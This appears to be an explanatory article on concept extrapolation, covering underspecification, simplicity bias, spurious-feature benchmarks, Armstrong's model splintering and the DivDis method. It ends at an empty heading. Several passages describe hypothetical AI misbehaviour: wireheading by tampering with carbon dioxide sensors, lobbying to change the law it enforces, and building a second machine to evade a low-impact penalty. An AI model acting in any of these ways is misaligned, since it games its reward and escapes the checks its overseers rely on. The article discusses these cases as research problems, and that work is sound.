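# Concept extrapolation by learning several training-consistent hypotheses and asking people to choose

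## How labelled data can leave a concept undecided

Concept extrapolation is the machine learning problem of carrying a concept that people taught a system by example into situations where the examples no longer settle which concept they meant. To train most classifiers, people label a set of inputs and run a procedure that adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Several concepts can match the same labels, though, and training returns one of them without anybody having decided which. One family of methods learns several of the matching concepts at once, finds inputs on which they differ, and asks a person about those inputs. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) formally defines concept extrapolation as producing a classifier that reproduces the desired concept on a new kind of input, given labelled examples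 of the old kind and unlabelled examples of the new.

In the standard example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals labels every photograph correctly, but so does one that uses only the colour of the ground, with green for "cow" and beige for "camel". The two classifiers would label a cow in the desert differently, and nobody can tell from the training photographs alone which label their makers wanted.

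Lee, Yao and Finn (2023) use the example in this strict form in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It comes from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which most, but not all, of the cows stand on pasture. The example also has a basis in real observation. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs of cows. It labelled the one taken on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside photograph, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but no animal. For the other, its most specific animal label was "mammal".

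Three photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and her co-authors also measured a classifier's error rate on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. The classifier got 19% of animal images wrong at the locations where it had trained and 41% wrong at new locations in the same region with the same species. Lighting and camera type also vary between locations, so the background may not explain the whole gap.

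### Several hypotheses, one set of labels

The labelled photographs are the source data, and the target data are the new, initially unlabelled photographs on which people will use the classifier. A hypothesis is any function from inputs to labels that the network could learn, and it is training-consistent if it fits the source data with almost no error. "Is a cow" and "has a grass background" are both training-consistent here. The intended concept is the hypothesis that the people who supplied the labels meant, if they meant one. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in training but is not what the label means. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. That expectation comes from knowledge about cows that the photographs do not contain.

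Underspecification occurs when several training-consistent hypotheses give different answers on new inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) popularised the term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. To test for it, they trained the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and checked that every copy scored equally well on held-out data. They then gave the copies harder tests of the behaviour that users would care about. The copies' results differed in every application they tried, from computer vision to medical records.

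D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from an older one, in which an unintended feature improves accuracy beyond what the intended concept can achieve. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous, and a network that diagnoses lesions can learn to look for the ink. Since the marks may carry information that the skin itself does not show, a network that looked only at skin would score worse on such data than one that also used the ink. In the cow and camel case, the intended concept scores perfectly, but so does a rival. Lee and colleagues describe a medical example closer to that case. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier that learns "has a drain" does well in training but badly on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

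### Why more data of the same kind do not help

The obvious remedy is to collect more photographs. To see why it fails, write F for all the functions that the network could learn and L(f) for the expected loss of a function f on the source distribution. Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set as

F_ε = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε}

for some small ε. Let the loss be the error rate, and let there be two labels. Take any two members of the set. Wherever they differ, one of them is wrong, and each is wrong on at most a share ε of source inputs, so they differ on at most 2ε of them. With ε at 0.01 that is two photographs in a hundred. With ε at zero they never differ on source data. A million more cows on grass and camels on sand would leave the score level, and so would a held-out validation set, because it comes from the same distribution.

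When ε is above zero, enough data will rank the members by their exact error rates, but the intended concept may not rank first. If a few photographs show a blurred animal on clear ground, the background classifier will have the lower error rate.

Labelled data cannot distinguish the intended concept from a spurious feature when the two are completely correlated. (In the formal version of Daniels and colleagues, the correlation between the concepts is exactly 1 on the source distribution and below 1 on the target distribution.) An incomplete correlation leaves some evidence for telling them apart. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, with cows on green pasture 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Their method looks for features on which the same classifier is best in both places. It should discard "green", because the link between "green" and "cow" changes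 from country to country. *Invariant Risk Minimization* has a sizeable following, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) restates that its method needs the spurious correlation to vary across the training environments, which it would not do if every cow in every country stood on grass.

Methods that give extra weight to rare examples have the same problem, since they cannot add weight to a group with no examples. The missing information has to come from outside the labelled data.

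### What unlabelled target data add

F_ε is usually infinite, because slightly changing a network's weights produces a different function that may well classify every photograph identically. Lee and colleagues reduce the set by treating two functions as the same if they agree on every example in the unlabelled target data. Each example has two possible answers, so n examples divide the functions into at most 2ⁿ classes, or 1,048,576 for twenty photographs.

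The number of possible patterns is finite, but for 300 photographs the bound has 91 digits. If every pattern really remained possible, asking a person would be close to useless. With twenty photographs, labelling one would rule out half of the patterns but leave the other nineteen photographs as undecided as before, so the person would have to label all twenty. Settling a concept with a handful of labels requires a short list of candidates, which the bound doesn't provide. The target data do help show which differences between functions matter, since two functions that differ only on images nobody will ever encounter can count as one.

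The rest of the narrowing comes from the training procedure. Large networks can represent a huge number of these patterns, since they can fit even random labels, but training reaches some far more easily than others.

### Simplicity bias

When several hypotheses fit the training data, a network usually learns one that relies on the simplest feature that predicts the label. This tendency is called simplicity bias, and Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme it can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to separate the classes by that feature. In a test with images, they stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10 one above the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label.

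To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half among the test images, which broke its link to the label, and left the other half alone. Shuffling the vehicles did not change the network's accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. Four standard architectures all behaved this way, even though the vehicles were not too hard to learn. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicle task alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that the network also relied mainly on the digit when the images included all ten digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

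In Shah and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data, networks relied on one simple feature even when 249 complex ones were available. They did so even when the simple feature predicted only 95% of labels and each complex feature predicted all of them. This second result is more troubling than the cow and camel case, because the ordinary source data favoured the complex features and the networks still relied on the simple one.

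These data are constructed so that one feature is far easier to learn than the rest, and the gap may be narrower in ordinary photographs. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises the current view, which is that a network's choice of feature depends on both how reliably the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. The bias also helps networks generalise, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), so removing it entirely would be undesirable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that no generic solution was known, proposes one, and leaves open whether it works in larger networks.

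*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) gives a useful way to think about whether a large enough data set would overcome the bias. It treats learning as compression and adds the bits needed to describe the hypothesis to the bits needed to describe the labels once the hypothesis is known. A complex feature reduces this total only when it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description of the hypothesis.

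Suppose that the animal classifier takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the background classifier, and that the background classifier mislabels 5% of photographs. Correcting those errors takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, so after roughly 3,500 photographs the animal classifier gives the shorter total description. If animal and background are completely correlated in the source data, the background classifier makes no errors there, and its total description stays 1,000 bits shorter however many such photographs are added.

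An ordinary ensemble does not solve this problem. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, typically from different random starting points, and these models do not reliably spread out over the near-optimal set. Shah and colleagues found that on their data sets the ensemble still relied only on the simplest feature. Daniels and colleagues likewise note that ensemble members often converge on similar solutions when the bias towards one solution is strong.

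D'Amour and colleagues found that changing the seed is enough to change a model's behaviour, which may seem to conflict with this. The difference is probably that every seed leads to the same feature when it is much simpler than its rivals, whereas chance determines which one a model learns when the rivals are close. Changing the seed is therefore not a dependable way to get different hypotheses. Twenty networks that all classify by the digit will also agree confidently on an image whose digit and vehicle conflict, so their agreement is no evidence that the concept is settled. This is the reason for training the ensemble members to disagree on target data.

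### The standard test sets

Researchers test that idea on a few data sets, most of which have a known spurious feature. Three come from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Sagawa and colleagues made one of these, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

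One CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 portraits of celebrities, of which 1,387 show blond men. One version of MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The contradictions tend to contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so a model can score well by spotting those words.

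All three correlations are incomplete. Lee and colleagues made them complete by deleting the minority groups from the source data, left the target data unchanged, and marked the new versions "-CC". The table gives the forms that Daniels and colleagues use, along with two sets of joined images.

| Test set | Label | Spurious feature | Source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | waterbird or landbird | background | waterbirds on water, landbirds on land |
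| CelebA-CC | blond or dark hair | gender | blond women, dark-haired men |
| MultiNLI-CC, two labels | contradiction or not | negation words | contradictions with such words, other pairs without |
| MNIST with CIFAR | car or truck | digit | 0 with cars, 1 with trucks |
| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST | top or bottom garment | digit | 0 with tops, 1 with bottoms |

(CelebA-CC is not quite one data set. Lee and colleagues built four versions from other pairs of attributes, such as an open mouth and lipstick.)

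Camelyon17 has 455,954 source images of lymph node tissue, labelled as tumour or normal, and 600,030 unlabelled target images from a hospital not included in the source data. Nobody planted a spurious feature in these images or has a list of the ones they contain. This makes the test closer to practice, but a good score on it does not show which concepts a method separated. The "-CC" sets can show this, but only for a neat pair of concepts that the builders knew about in advance.

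### Two measures

Suppose that the target data are 100 photographs, sorted by animal and by ground.

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 40 | 10 |
| **Camel** | 15 | 35 |

The background classifier gets all 40 cows on grass and all 35 camels on sand right, for an average accuracy of 75%, but it gets none of the cows on sand right. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst, so here it is zero. A partly improved classifier might correctly label 38 cows on grass, 4 cows on sand, 9 camels on grass and 34 camels on sand. Its average accuracy is 85%, and its worst-group accuracy is 40%, from the cows on sand. Sagawa and colleagues measured a similar gap in practice with ordinary training on CelebA, where average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

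The disagreement rate is the share of target data on which two concepts give different labels. Here the animal classifier and the background classifier differ on the 10 cows on sand and the 15 camels on grass, so the rate is 25%. Daniels and colleagues call this the mix rate, and with more than two concepts they count every input on which at least two concepts differ. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, instead use the spurious ratio, which is the share of data on which the spurious hypothesis agrees with the true one. It equals one minus the disagreement rate, or 75% here. A spurious ratio of 1 means complete correlation, 0.5 means that the spurious hypothesis does not help to predict the true label, and 0 means that the two always give opposite answers. The "mix ratio" of Lee and colleagues is a different quantity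 that describes how far the source data depart from complete correlation.

The disagreement rate is also the chance that labelling a randomly chosen photograph will separate the two classifiers. Here that chance is one in four, because they disagree on 25 of the 100 photographs. At a disagreement rate of 10%, there is about a 19% chance that sixteen photographs chosen at random from a large collection would all be ones on which the classifiers agree, so that labelling them would not separate the two.

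## Model splintering and what it does to goals

A classifier that tells cows from camels by the colour of the ground fails when shown a cow in the desert. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Daniels on the 2025 paper, sees this as a mild case of a broader problem. Sometimes a system's whole description of the world changes, and a goal that people stated in the old description has no clear meaning in the new one. Armstrong named this model splintering in a 2020 post, which later papers such as *CoinRun* (2023) cite. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview by Daniel Filan, he puts the mild and drastic cases on one continuum. It runs from asking whether a car is still a car after a new coat of paint to cases where people or machines change their minds about what the world is made of, as physicists did when they gave up the ether.

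### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong's companion post, *Technical model refinement formalism*, describes a model of the world as M = (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, which are things that can be true of the world or take a value in it, such as the temperature in room 3 at 12:01. E is the set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model allows. Q is a probability distribution over those environments, so it describes which feature values tend to occur together. In a model of a gas, Q would encode the law relating temperature to pressure, volume and the amount of gas.

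Q also gives the features most of their meaning. Considered only as sets of possible values, temperature and the frequency of a beam of light are the same feature, since each is a positive number. The way temperature varies with pressure and volume distinguishes it from frequency. A person who tells a machine to keep the temperature down is relying on such relations, and some of them may fail in circumstances that the model leaves out.

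### Bleggs and rubes

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky invented a sorting job that shows what happens then. A factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into bleggs and rubes. Bleggs are blue, furred and egg-shaped, and they glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow. In *"Generalised" models*, a set of slides from his time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong adds an object that is hard to sort, a furred red egg that contains vanadium but does not glow.

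The old model has five features, each with two possible values. The formalism starts with all 1,024 ways of marking those ten values true or false, some of which describe objects that are both red and blue or have no colour. If each feature must have exactly one value, 32 kinds of object remain. The worker has met two of them, so E has two members, and Q might give each a probability of one half. Suppose a machine takes over the job and its reward R is 1 for a blegg and 0 for a rube.

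To cope with the mixed egg, the machine needs a new model M\* = (F\*, E\*, Q\*). Here E\* contains all 32 kinds. Armstrong calls M\* a refinement of M if some map q takes part of E\* onto the whole of E, and the new probabilities, translated back through q, are at least as good as the old ones. "Good" means some mixture of accuracy and simplicity, but Armstrong does not specify the mixture. M\* easily meets both conditions, because q sends bleggs to bleggs and rubes to rubes, and the odds between those two need not change.

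The reward must also be carried over from M to M\*. A new reward R\* is a refactoring of R if it agrees with R wherever q applies, so that R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)). This determines the reward for two kinds of object but not for the other thirty. Even if rewards can only be 0 or 1, there are 2³⁰ refactorings, just over a billion. Armstrong therefore looks for a natural refactoring, meaning one that is simple or natural in some other sense. If there is no unique natural refactoring, the move from M to M\* has splintered the reward.

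| What the reward was for | Blegg | Rube | Red, dark, furred egg with vanadium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being blue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Glowing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Having fur | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Being egg-shaped | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Containing vanadium | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These five readings are about equally simple. A majority vote among them gives "blegg" by three to two, but voting is itself a sixth reading, and it fits the old labels no better than the others. The right answer depends on why people wanted the objects sorted. If the factory extracts vanadium, the objects should be sorted by metal, and the other features were just quick ways of guessing which metal was inside. The red egg is useless if the factory sells blue ornaments, because then only colour matters.

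This definition depends heavily on the word "natural", which Armstrong does not define. If it meant "simplest for a neural network to learn", the reward for spotting cows might have a unique natural refactoring as a reward for spotting grass. In that case, nothing would have splintered under the definition, even though the machine would be confidently wrong.

Many changes to a model do no damage to the goals defined in it. Physicists extended Newton's mechanics from the Earth to the solar system, and later added electromagnetism, without making momentum ambiguous. A reward for momentum would carry over to any model in which momentum still makes sense. Temperature carries over less neatly. Armstrong told AXRP that the everyday idea of hot and cold has two direct successors, the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the feeling that neuroscientists study.

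### Problems and responses

Someone who collects bleggs has a different problem from someone who only catalogues them, and Armstrong's later work uses four terms to distinguish such cases. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, explains the terms using the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and the other features of death accompanied it: the person never responded again and the brain decayed. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

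Model splintering happens when a concept breaks down in new circumstances, as the concept of death did when medicine changed. Concept extrapolation extends the concept to the new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they adopted the concept of brain death. If a machine's goal is to prevent deaths, the goal breaks down along with the concept. This breakdown of the goal is called value splintering, and repairing the goal is called value extrapolation.

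| | Any concept | A goal, value or reward |
|---|---|---|
| **It breaks down when the model changes** | model splintering | value splintering |
| **Somebody extends it to the new model** | concept extrapolation | value extrapolation |

Franklin and colleagues think that nearly every concept can splinter, because nearly all of them refer to bundles of correlated features. They exempt only concepts that people can express mathematically. That exemption looks too broad, because *Technical model refinement formalism* lists inertial mass among the features that splinter, and physicists define inertial mass mathematically.

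### How a reward comes apart

A concept can splinter before the goal that depends on it does. Armstrong's post *Reward splintering for AI design* describes these stages using the example of a machine trained to leave its users happy. After each conversation, the user clicks "happy", which gives the machine a reward of 1, or "disappointed", which gives it 0.

The machine first adds the user's initial mood to its model. This improves its predictions of clicks and gives no reason to doubt that clicks are what count. The machine then adds a second feature, whether the user smiled, and finds that smiles match the reward almost perfectly in the old data. The feature behind the reward has now splintered, since the trainers might have been rewarding clicks, smiles or a mixture. The reward itself is still intact, because clicks and smiles have risen together in everything the machine has seen. The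 reward splinters when the machine learns of cases where clicks and smiles diverge, such as a smiling user who leaves before the survey or a bored one who clicks at random.

Franklin and colleagues describe splintering as a variation on out-of-distribution behaviour, the machine learning term for what a system does with inputs unlike its training data. The smile example shows that the two differ somewhat, because splintering can come from the system's own learning. At the second stage, the machine received no new input, but it learned to detect something new in its old data, and its goal could then be interpreted in a second way.

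A machine can also break a correlation by acting. Suppose its goal is to enforce the law, which stays fixed during training. If the machine later becomes powerful enough to influence the law, it could raise its score by getting the law changed to something easier to enforce. Armstrong wants a machine to treat such cases with extra caution. But further learning can sometimes help. A machine with separate rewards for happy users and for law enforcement has no instructions for when they conflict, but it may learn that both were instances of what its programmers approve of, and approval may settle the conflict.

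To detect splintering, Armstrong proposes comparing what the machine could achieve by pursuing each reading alone with what it could achieve by pursuing all of them at once. Each candidate reward r has a fit

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d(r, R) is its distance from the given reward R on the labelled data and c(r) is its complexity. Let m(r) be the expected value of r under the policy that maximises it. The measure of splintering is then

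Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

Suppose clicks and smiles each have a fit of ½. The best policy for clicks scores 1 on clicks and 0 on smiles, the best policy for smiles does the reverse, and no policy does better on the mixture. The first term is then ½ + ½ = 1 and the second is ½, so the measure is 0.5. If another policy scores 0.9 on both, the second term rises to 0.9 and the measure drops to 0.1.

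Clicks and smiles still differ in the same situations as before, so their disagreement rate there has not changed, but the harm from leaving the question open has. For a machine that acts, the measure is therefore a better guide than the disagreement rate to when a person's answer is worth having. However, the measure is much harder to compute, because someone must list the candidate rewards and find the best policy for each.

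### Low-impact agents, wireheading and the rest

Armstrong's broadest claim is that splintering underlies most known failures of AI safety methods. Armstrong's slides recast ten problems as cases of splintering, the last of them "the whole friendly AI problem".

Low-impact agents are one of the ten. They are meant to do their jobs without large side effects. Nobody can list every side effect, so designers use a measurable proxy. In Alexander Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, an agent is penalized for changing how well it could pursue various other goals. This works in ordinary situations because an agent that seizes resources or wrecks the room changes those abilities a lot. Armstrong objects that the link between the penalty and side effects holds only in ordinary situations. An agent might, for instance, build a second machine to act on its behalf while leaving its own abilities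 unchanged. The penalty would stay small while the impact grew, and the designers would need some way to extend "low impact" itself to the new case.

Wireheading occurs when a machine takes control of its own reward signal. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI whose reward rises as a network of sensors reports less carbon dioxide. Lowering the readings and lowering the concentration amount to the same goal until the AI can tamper with the sensors. They then become separate goals, and lowering the readings may be much easier.

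The first goal is also training-consistent, as in the cows and camels example. Armstrong went further in the AXRP interview, saying that the wireheading hypothesis is always the best explanation of the training data because it fits the data perfectly. An AI that learns from videos of happy people could conclude that its task is to produce more videos. He expects the intended reading, that there are real people who are sometimes happy, to rank not far behind. A system with a decent model of the world should find it far easier to connect the videos with human happiness than with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, ruling out the wireheading answer could leave something close to the right one at the top of the list. Armstrong said he believed this strongly but had not proved it, and the usefulness of learning several readings depends a good deal on whether it is true.

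The definition of splintering is broad enough to include a repainted car, so almost any failure in new circumstances counts, and fitting ten problems under it is not very impressive. Grouping them becomes interesting if one remedy helps with several. Locks on the carbon dioxide sensors wouldn't meet that test, because they would make wireheading harder but do nothing for the problem of low impact.

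In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, a post of 31 August, Armstrong (2026) accepts that this is the crux. He now uses the term "value generalisation", and still holds that most alignment failures are failures of it and that alignment probably cannot be split into smaller problems. But he calls the grouping a judgement call, and writes that the way to check it is to attempt the project and see whether it succeeds quickly or breaks into disconnected problems.

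The 2026 post also argues that goals are harder to carry over than descriptions. Scientists can drop a concept that is no longer useful, as they dropped vitalism, the theory that living things run on a special force, but people who tell a machine to avoid human suffering cannot let it drop "suffering". Some concept has to fill that role in the new model, and even unlimited observation would not determine which, because the choice is partly moral. This seems right, whether or not the ten problems belong together.

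### If concepts are always splintering

Filan raised a harder objection with Armstrong on AXRP, asking whether concepts are splintering all the time. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer than ever before on almost any day, so almost every day differs from all the training data in at least one respect. For any concept, there is a rival that behaves identically until the blockchain reaches a certain length and then reverses.

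Armstrong said yes, but that the useful and acceptable extrapolations are far fewer than the possible ones. He would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in a person's behaviour pointed to it, much as people ignore the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which is roughly green until some date and blue afterwards. Filan then asked how a machine should tell an irrelevant new feature, such as the length of the blockchain, from a crucial one, such as everybody losing consciousness. Armstrong answered that people can judge this very clearly. They can, but that judgement is part of what the machine was supposed to learn, so his answer leaves much of the problem for people to solve.

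Armstrong's fallback is to have the machine act conservatively and satisfy several readings moderately well. For example, it could add up the logarithms of the different rewards, so that neglecting any one of them drags down the total. Filan replied with the example of a saver whose goal could be read as a bank balance that is always high, or as one that is high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. Past that point the two readings are exact opposites, so no compromise serves both. Armstrong agreed that the method does not really work for directly opposed values and described it as a placeholder.

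A commenter on *Reward splintering for AI design* doubted that splintering requires a change of circumstances. In the commenter's view, features apply by degrees, so one thing might match a desirable feature at 84% and an undesirable one at 52%. A machine could face that conflict even with inputs much like its training data. If this is right, some of what looks like splintering is ordinary vagueness in concepts, which was there before anything changed.

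Armstrong told AXRP that the mathematical formalism may be too general and that he was unsure it was useful except as a tool for thinking. He built it to convince himself that a single framework could express any change of world-model, however strange. The slides list "understandable transitions" as one of four aims but then describe the transitions as not so easy to understand. He saw how well concepts extrapolate as mainly a question for experiment.

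### The part that experiments can test

The experiments began with images, and an early one changed how Armstrong thought about the problem. As he described it to AXRP, each training image shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any of hundreds, since each curve of each zero is enough to identify the label. Which features matter depends on the unlabelled images. If these often pair a zero with a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but if the left half of a digit varies independently of the right half, other distinctions matter. The unlabelled images play the same role as the new world-model in the formalism, showing which features can vary independently.

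Daniels and colleagues turn this into a problem whose solutions can be scored. They start from a list of human concepts that are completely correlated in the source data. One of these concepts, C, is the intended one, and a classifier's error is the share of target inputs on which its answer differs from C. The idea of model splintering appears only in a remark that a model built for the source data may no longer work as intended on the target data.

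The formal version leaves out much of the original problem. Its list of concepts is complete from the start, so it doesn't represent a machine that learns to notice smiles and then interprets its goal in a new way. C also has a value for every possible input, so each new case has a right answer even if nobody has labelled it yet. Heart surgery fits these assumptions. A researcher could check whether a classifier had learned "the heart has stopped" or "the brain has died" by testing it on patients during a heart transplant, because doctors agree that those patients are alive. But if surgeons one day learn to rebuild a dead brain, researchers will have no correct label to test the classifier against until people decide what they want "death" to mean.

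## DivDis: heads with independent predictions, chosen by a few labels

In February 2022, Lee and colleagues released DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", one of the first methods designed for training data that leave the concept completely undecided. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. Its first stage, diversification, trains several hypotheses that fit the source data but give different predictions on the target data. Its second stage, disambiguation, picks one using a little extra information, usually the labels of a few target images. Later work has built on DivDis or used it for comparison. Benoit and colleagues re-tested it in 2023, and Daniels and colleagues use it as a baseline for their method, ACE.

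DivDis is meant for cases like the heart transplant, where each new input already has a correct label that somebody can supply. It also needs ambiguous source data, because the heads will not learn different functions if only one function fits the labels.

### The loss

A DivDis network has a shared body and several heads. The body turns an image into a list of numbers, and each head is an output layer that turns those numbers into its own prediction. Lee and colleagues use two heads unless they state otherwise. Extra heads add few parameters. In one small network, going from two heads to four raised the number of parameters from 3,428 to 3,496. Each training step uses one batch of labelled source images and one batch of unlabelled target images, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step.

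Training minimises the sum of three terms:

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

Here fᵢ is the i-th head, ŷᵢ is its prediction, and λ₁ and λ₂ are user-set weights. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, computed on the source data to keep every head training-consistent. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which is how much knowing one head's prediction helps in predicting the other's. The last term measures how far a head's mix of predicted labels on the target data is from an expected mix p(y).

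The mutual information between two heads is

MI = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of target images on which the first head answers a and the second answers b. The sum runs over all pairs of answers. It is zero exactly when the two sets of answers are statistically independent.

Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 of each combination of cow or camel and grass or sand. The first head classifies by the ground and predicts "cow" for grass. The table shows four possible second heads.

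| Second head | Both answer "cow" | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 bit |
| Contradicts the first | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Classifies by the animal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Always answers "cow" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

### Why independence and not opposition

Lee and colleagues decided against rewarding two heads for every disagreement, the most direct way to make them differ, because a head that always disagrees with another still uses the same feature. In the second row of the table, the two heads disagree on all 100 photographs, yet both base their predictions only on the ground. The first head's answer determines the second's, so their mutual information is as high as if the second head copied the first.

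(A contradicting head must still fit the source data, so it would have to answer one way on training photographs and the opposite way on new ones. A network could learn to do this if the new photographs came from, say, a different camera.)

Independence works well in this example because it forces the second head to be the animal classifier, provided both heads label the familiar kinds of photograph as they did in training, calling the 25 cows on grass "cow" and the 25 camels on sand "camel". The first head calls every photograph on grass "cow", which is half of all the photographs, so independence requires it to say "cow" for half of those that the second head calls "cow". Both heads call the 25 cows on grass "cow", so the second must also say "cow" for at least 25 photographs that the first calls "camel". The only ones left are the 25 cows on sand, so it must call all of them "cow". It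 can't also call a camel on grass "cow", because there would then have to be a 26th cow on sand.

The argument depends on having equal numbers of each combination. The 100 photographs used earlier to illustrate the disagreement rate have 40 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand, 15 camels on grass and 35 camels on sand, so the animal classifier and the background classifier have a mutual information of about 0.19 bits. Training can reduce the mutual information only by moving at least one head away from its concept. Benoit et al. and Daniels et al. both found that DivDis works best when the two concepts are uncorrelated in the target data.

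### The term against constant answers

The last row of the table shows why the third term is needed. A head that answers "cow" to every new photograph is independent of any other head because its answer never varies, so it satisfies the second term without having found a second concept. The third term penalises this head because all its answers are "cow", while the expected mix might be half cows and half camels. If users think the source and target data contain similar shares of each label, they can set p(y) to the shares in the source data.

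Adding this term raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC, the version of the bird test in which background and bird are completely correlated. It lowered worst-group accuracy by less than one percentage point on two of the four CelebA-CC versions. The exact value of p(y) seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues still got close to 80% on the standard Waterbirds set when they set the expected share of one label to 0.1.

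However, neither of the last two terms discourages uncertain predictions. DivDis computes both from the heads' probabilities, averaged over a batch. A head that gives every new photograph a 50% chance of being a cow is independent of every other head and matches an even mix of labels, so it scores zero on both terms. Daniels and colleagues consider this lack of pressure towards confident predictions one of the method's weaknesses.

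### What the heads learn on a simple problem

To see which functions this loss produces, Lee and colleagues first used points in a square. In the source data, one class fills the upper left quarter and the other fills the lower right. The target data cover all four quarters. A vertical line through the middle separates the two classes perfectly, as do a horizontal line and many slanted lines in between. The intended concept is the vertical line.

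For roughly the first hundred training steps, the two heads learned nearly the same boundary, and their mutual information rose as they came to fit the source data. Their boundaries then diverged, and each head came to rely on a different coordinate. The project page compares the loss to a repulsive force between functions. With 20 heads, each restricted to a straight line, the boundaries spread over the whole range of lines that fit the source data.

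The researchers also tested two variations on this problem. In one, they added noise to the horizontal coordinate, so that the vertical boundary no longer fitted the source data perfectly. One head still found that boundary, even though the horizontal one was now easier to learn. In the other, they gave each point three coordinates, any one of which was enough to predict the label. Networks trained separately all used a roughly equal blend of the three, whereas DivDis heads came much closer to using one coordinate each. This suggests that ordinary training can go wrong by settling on a mixture of concepts, as well as by picking the simplest one.

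### Three ways to choose a head

Once the heads differ, someone has to choose between them. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

In active querying, DivDis scores each target image x by the total difference between the heads' predictions, Σᵢ≠ⱼ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, and requests labels for the m highest-scoring images (16 by default), where labels are most informative. It then keeps the head that gets the most of these labels right. If one head predicts from the animal and the other from the background, the highest-scoring images would be cows on sand and camels on grass.

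In random querying, people label target images picked at random. Many of these will be cows on grass, on which the heads agree, so this method usually takes more labels. But people can label the images before the heads are trained, since the choice of images does not depend on the heads.

The third way needs no new labels. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a head's output, and a person can check whether those are the right parts. For a source image that joined a digit and a vehicle, the two heads gave the same answer, but one heat map covered the digit and the other covered the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the label referred to the vehicle could choose between the heads from that one image. If a data set already has outlines drawn around its objects, a program could compare the heat maps with those outlines.

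Inspection works best when the competing features occupy different parts of the image. In one version of CelebA-CC, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the spurious feature is lipstick. The heat maps for a head that detects open mouths and a head that detects lipstick would probably both highlight the area around the mouth, so they would be of little help in choosing between the two heads.

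If all three methods pick the same head, they give the same final accuracy and differ only in how much work people must do. None of them can pick a concept that no head has learned.

### How many labels the choice needs

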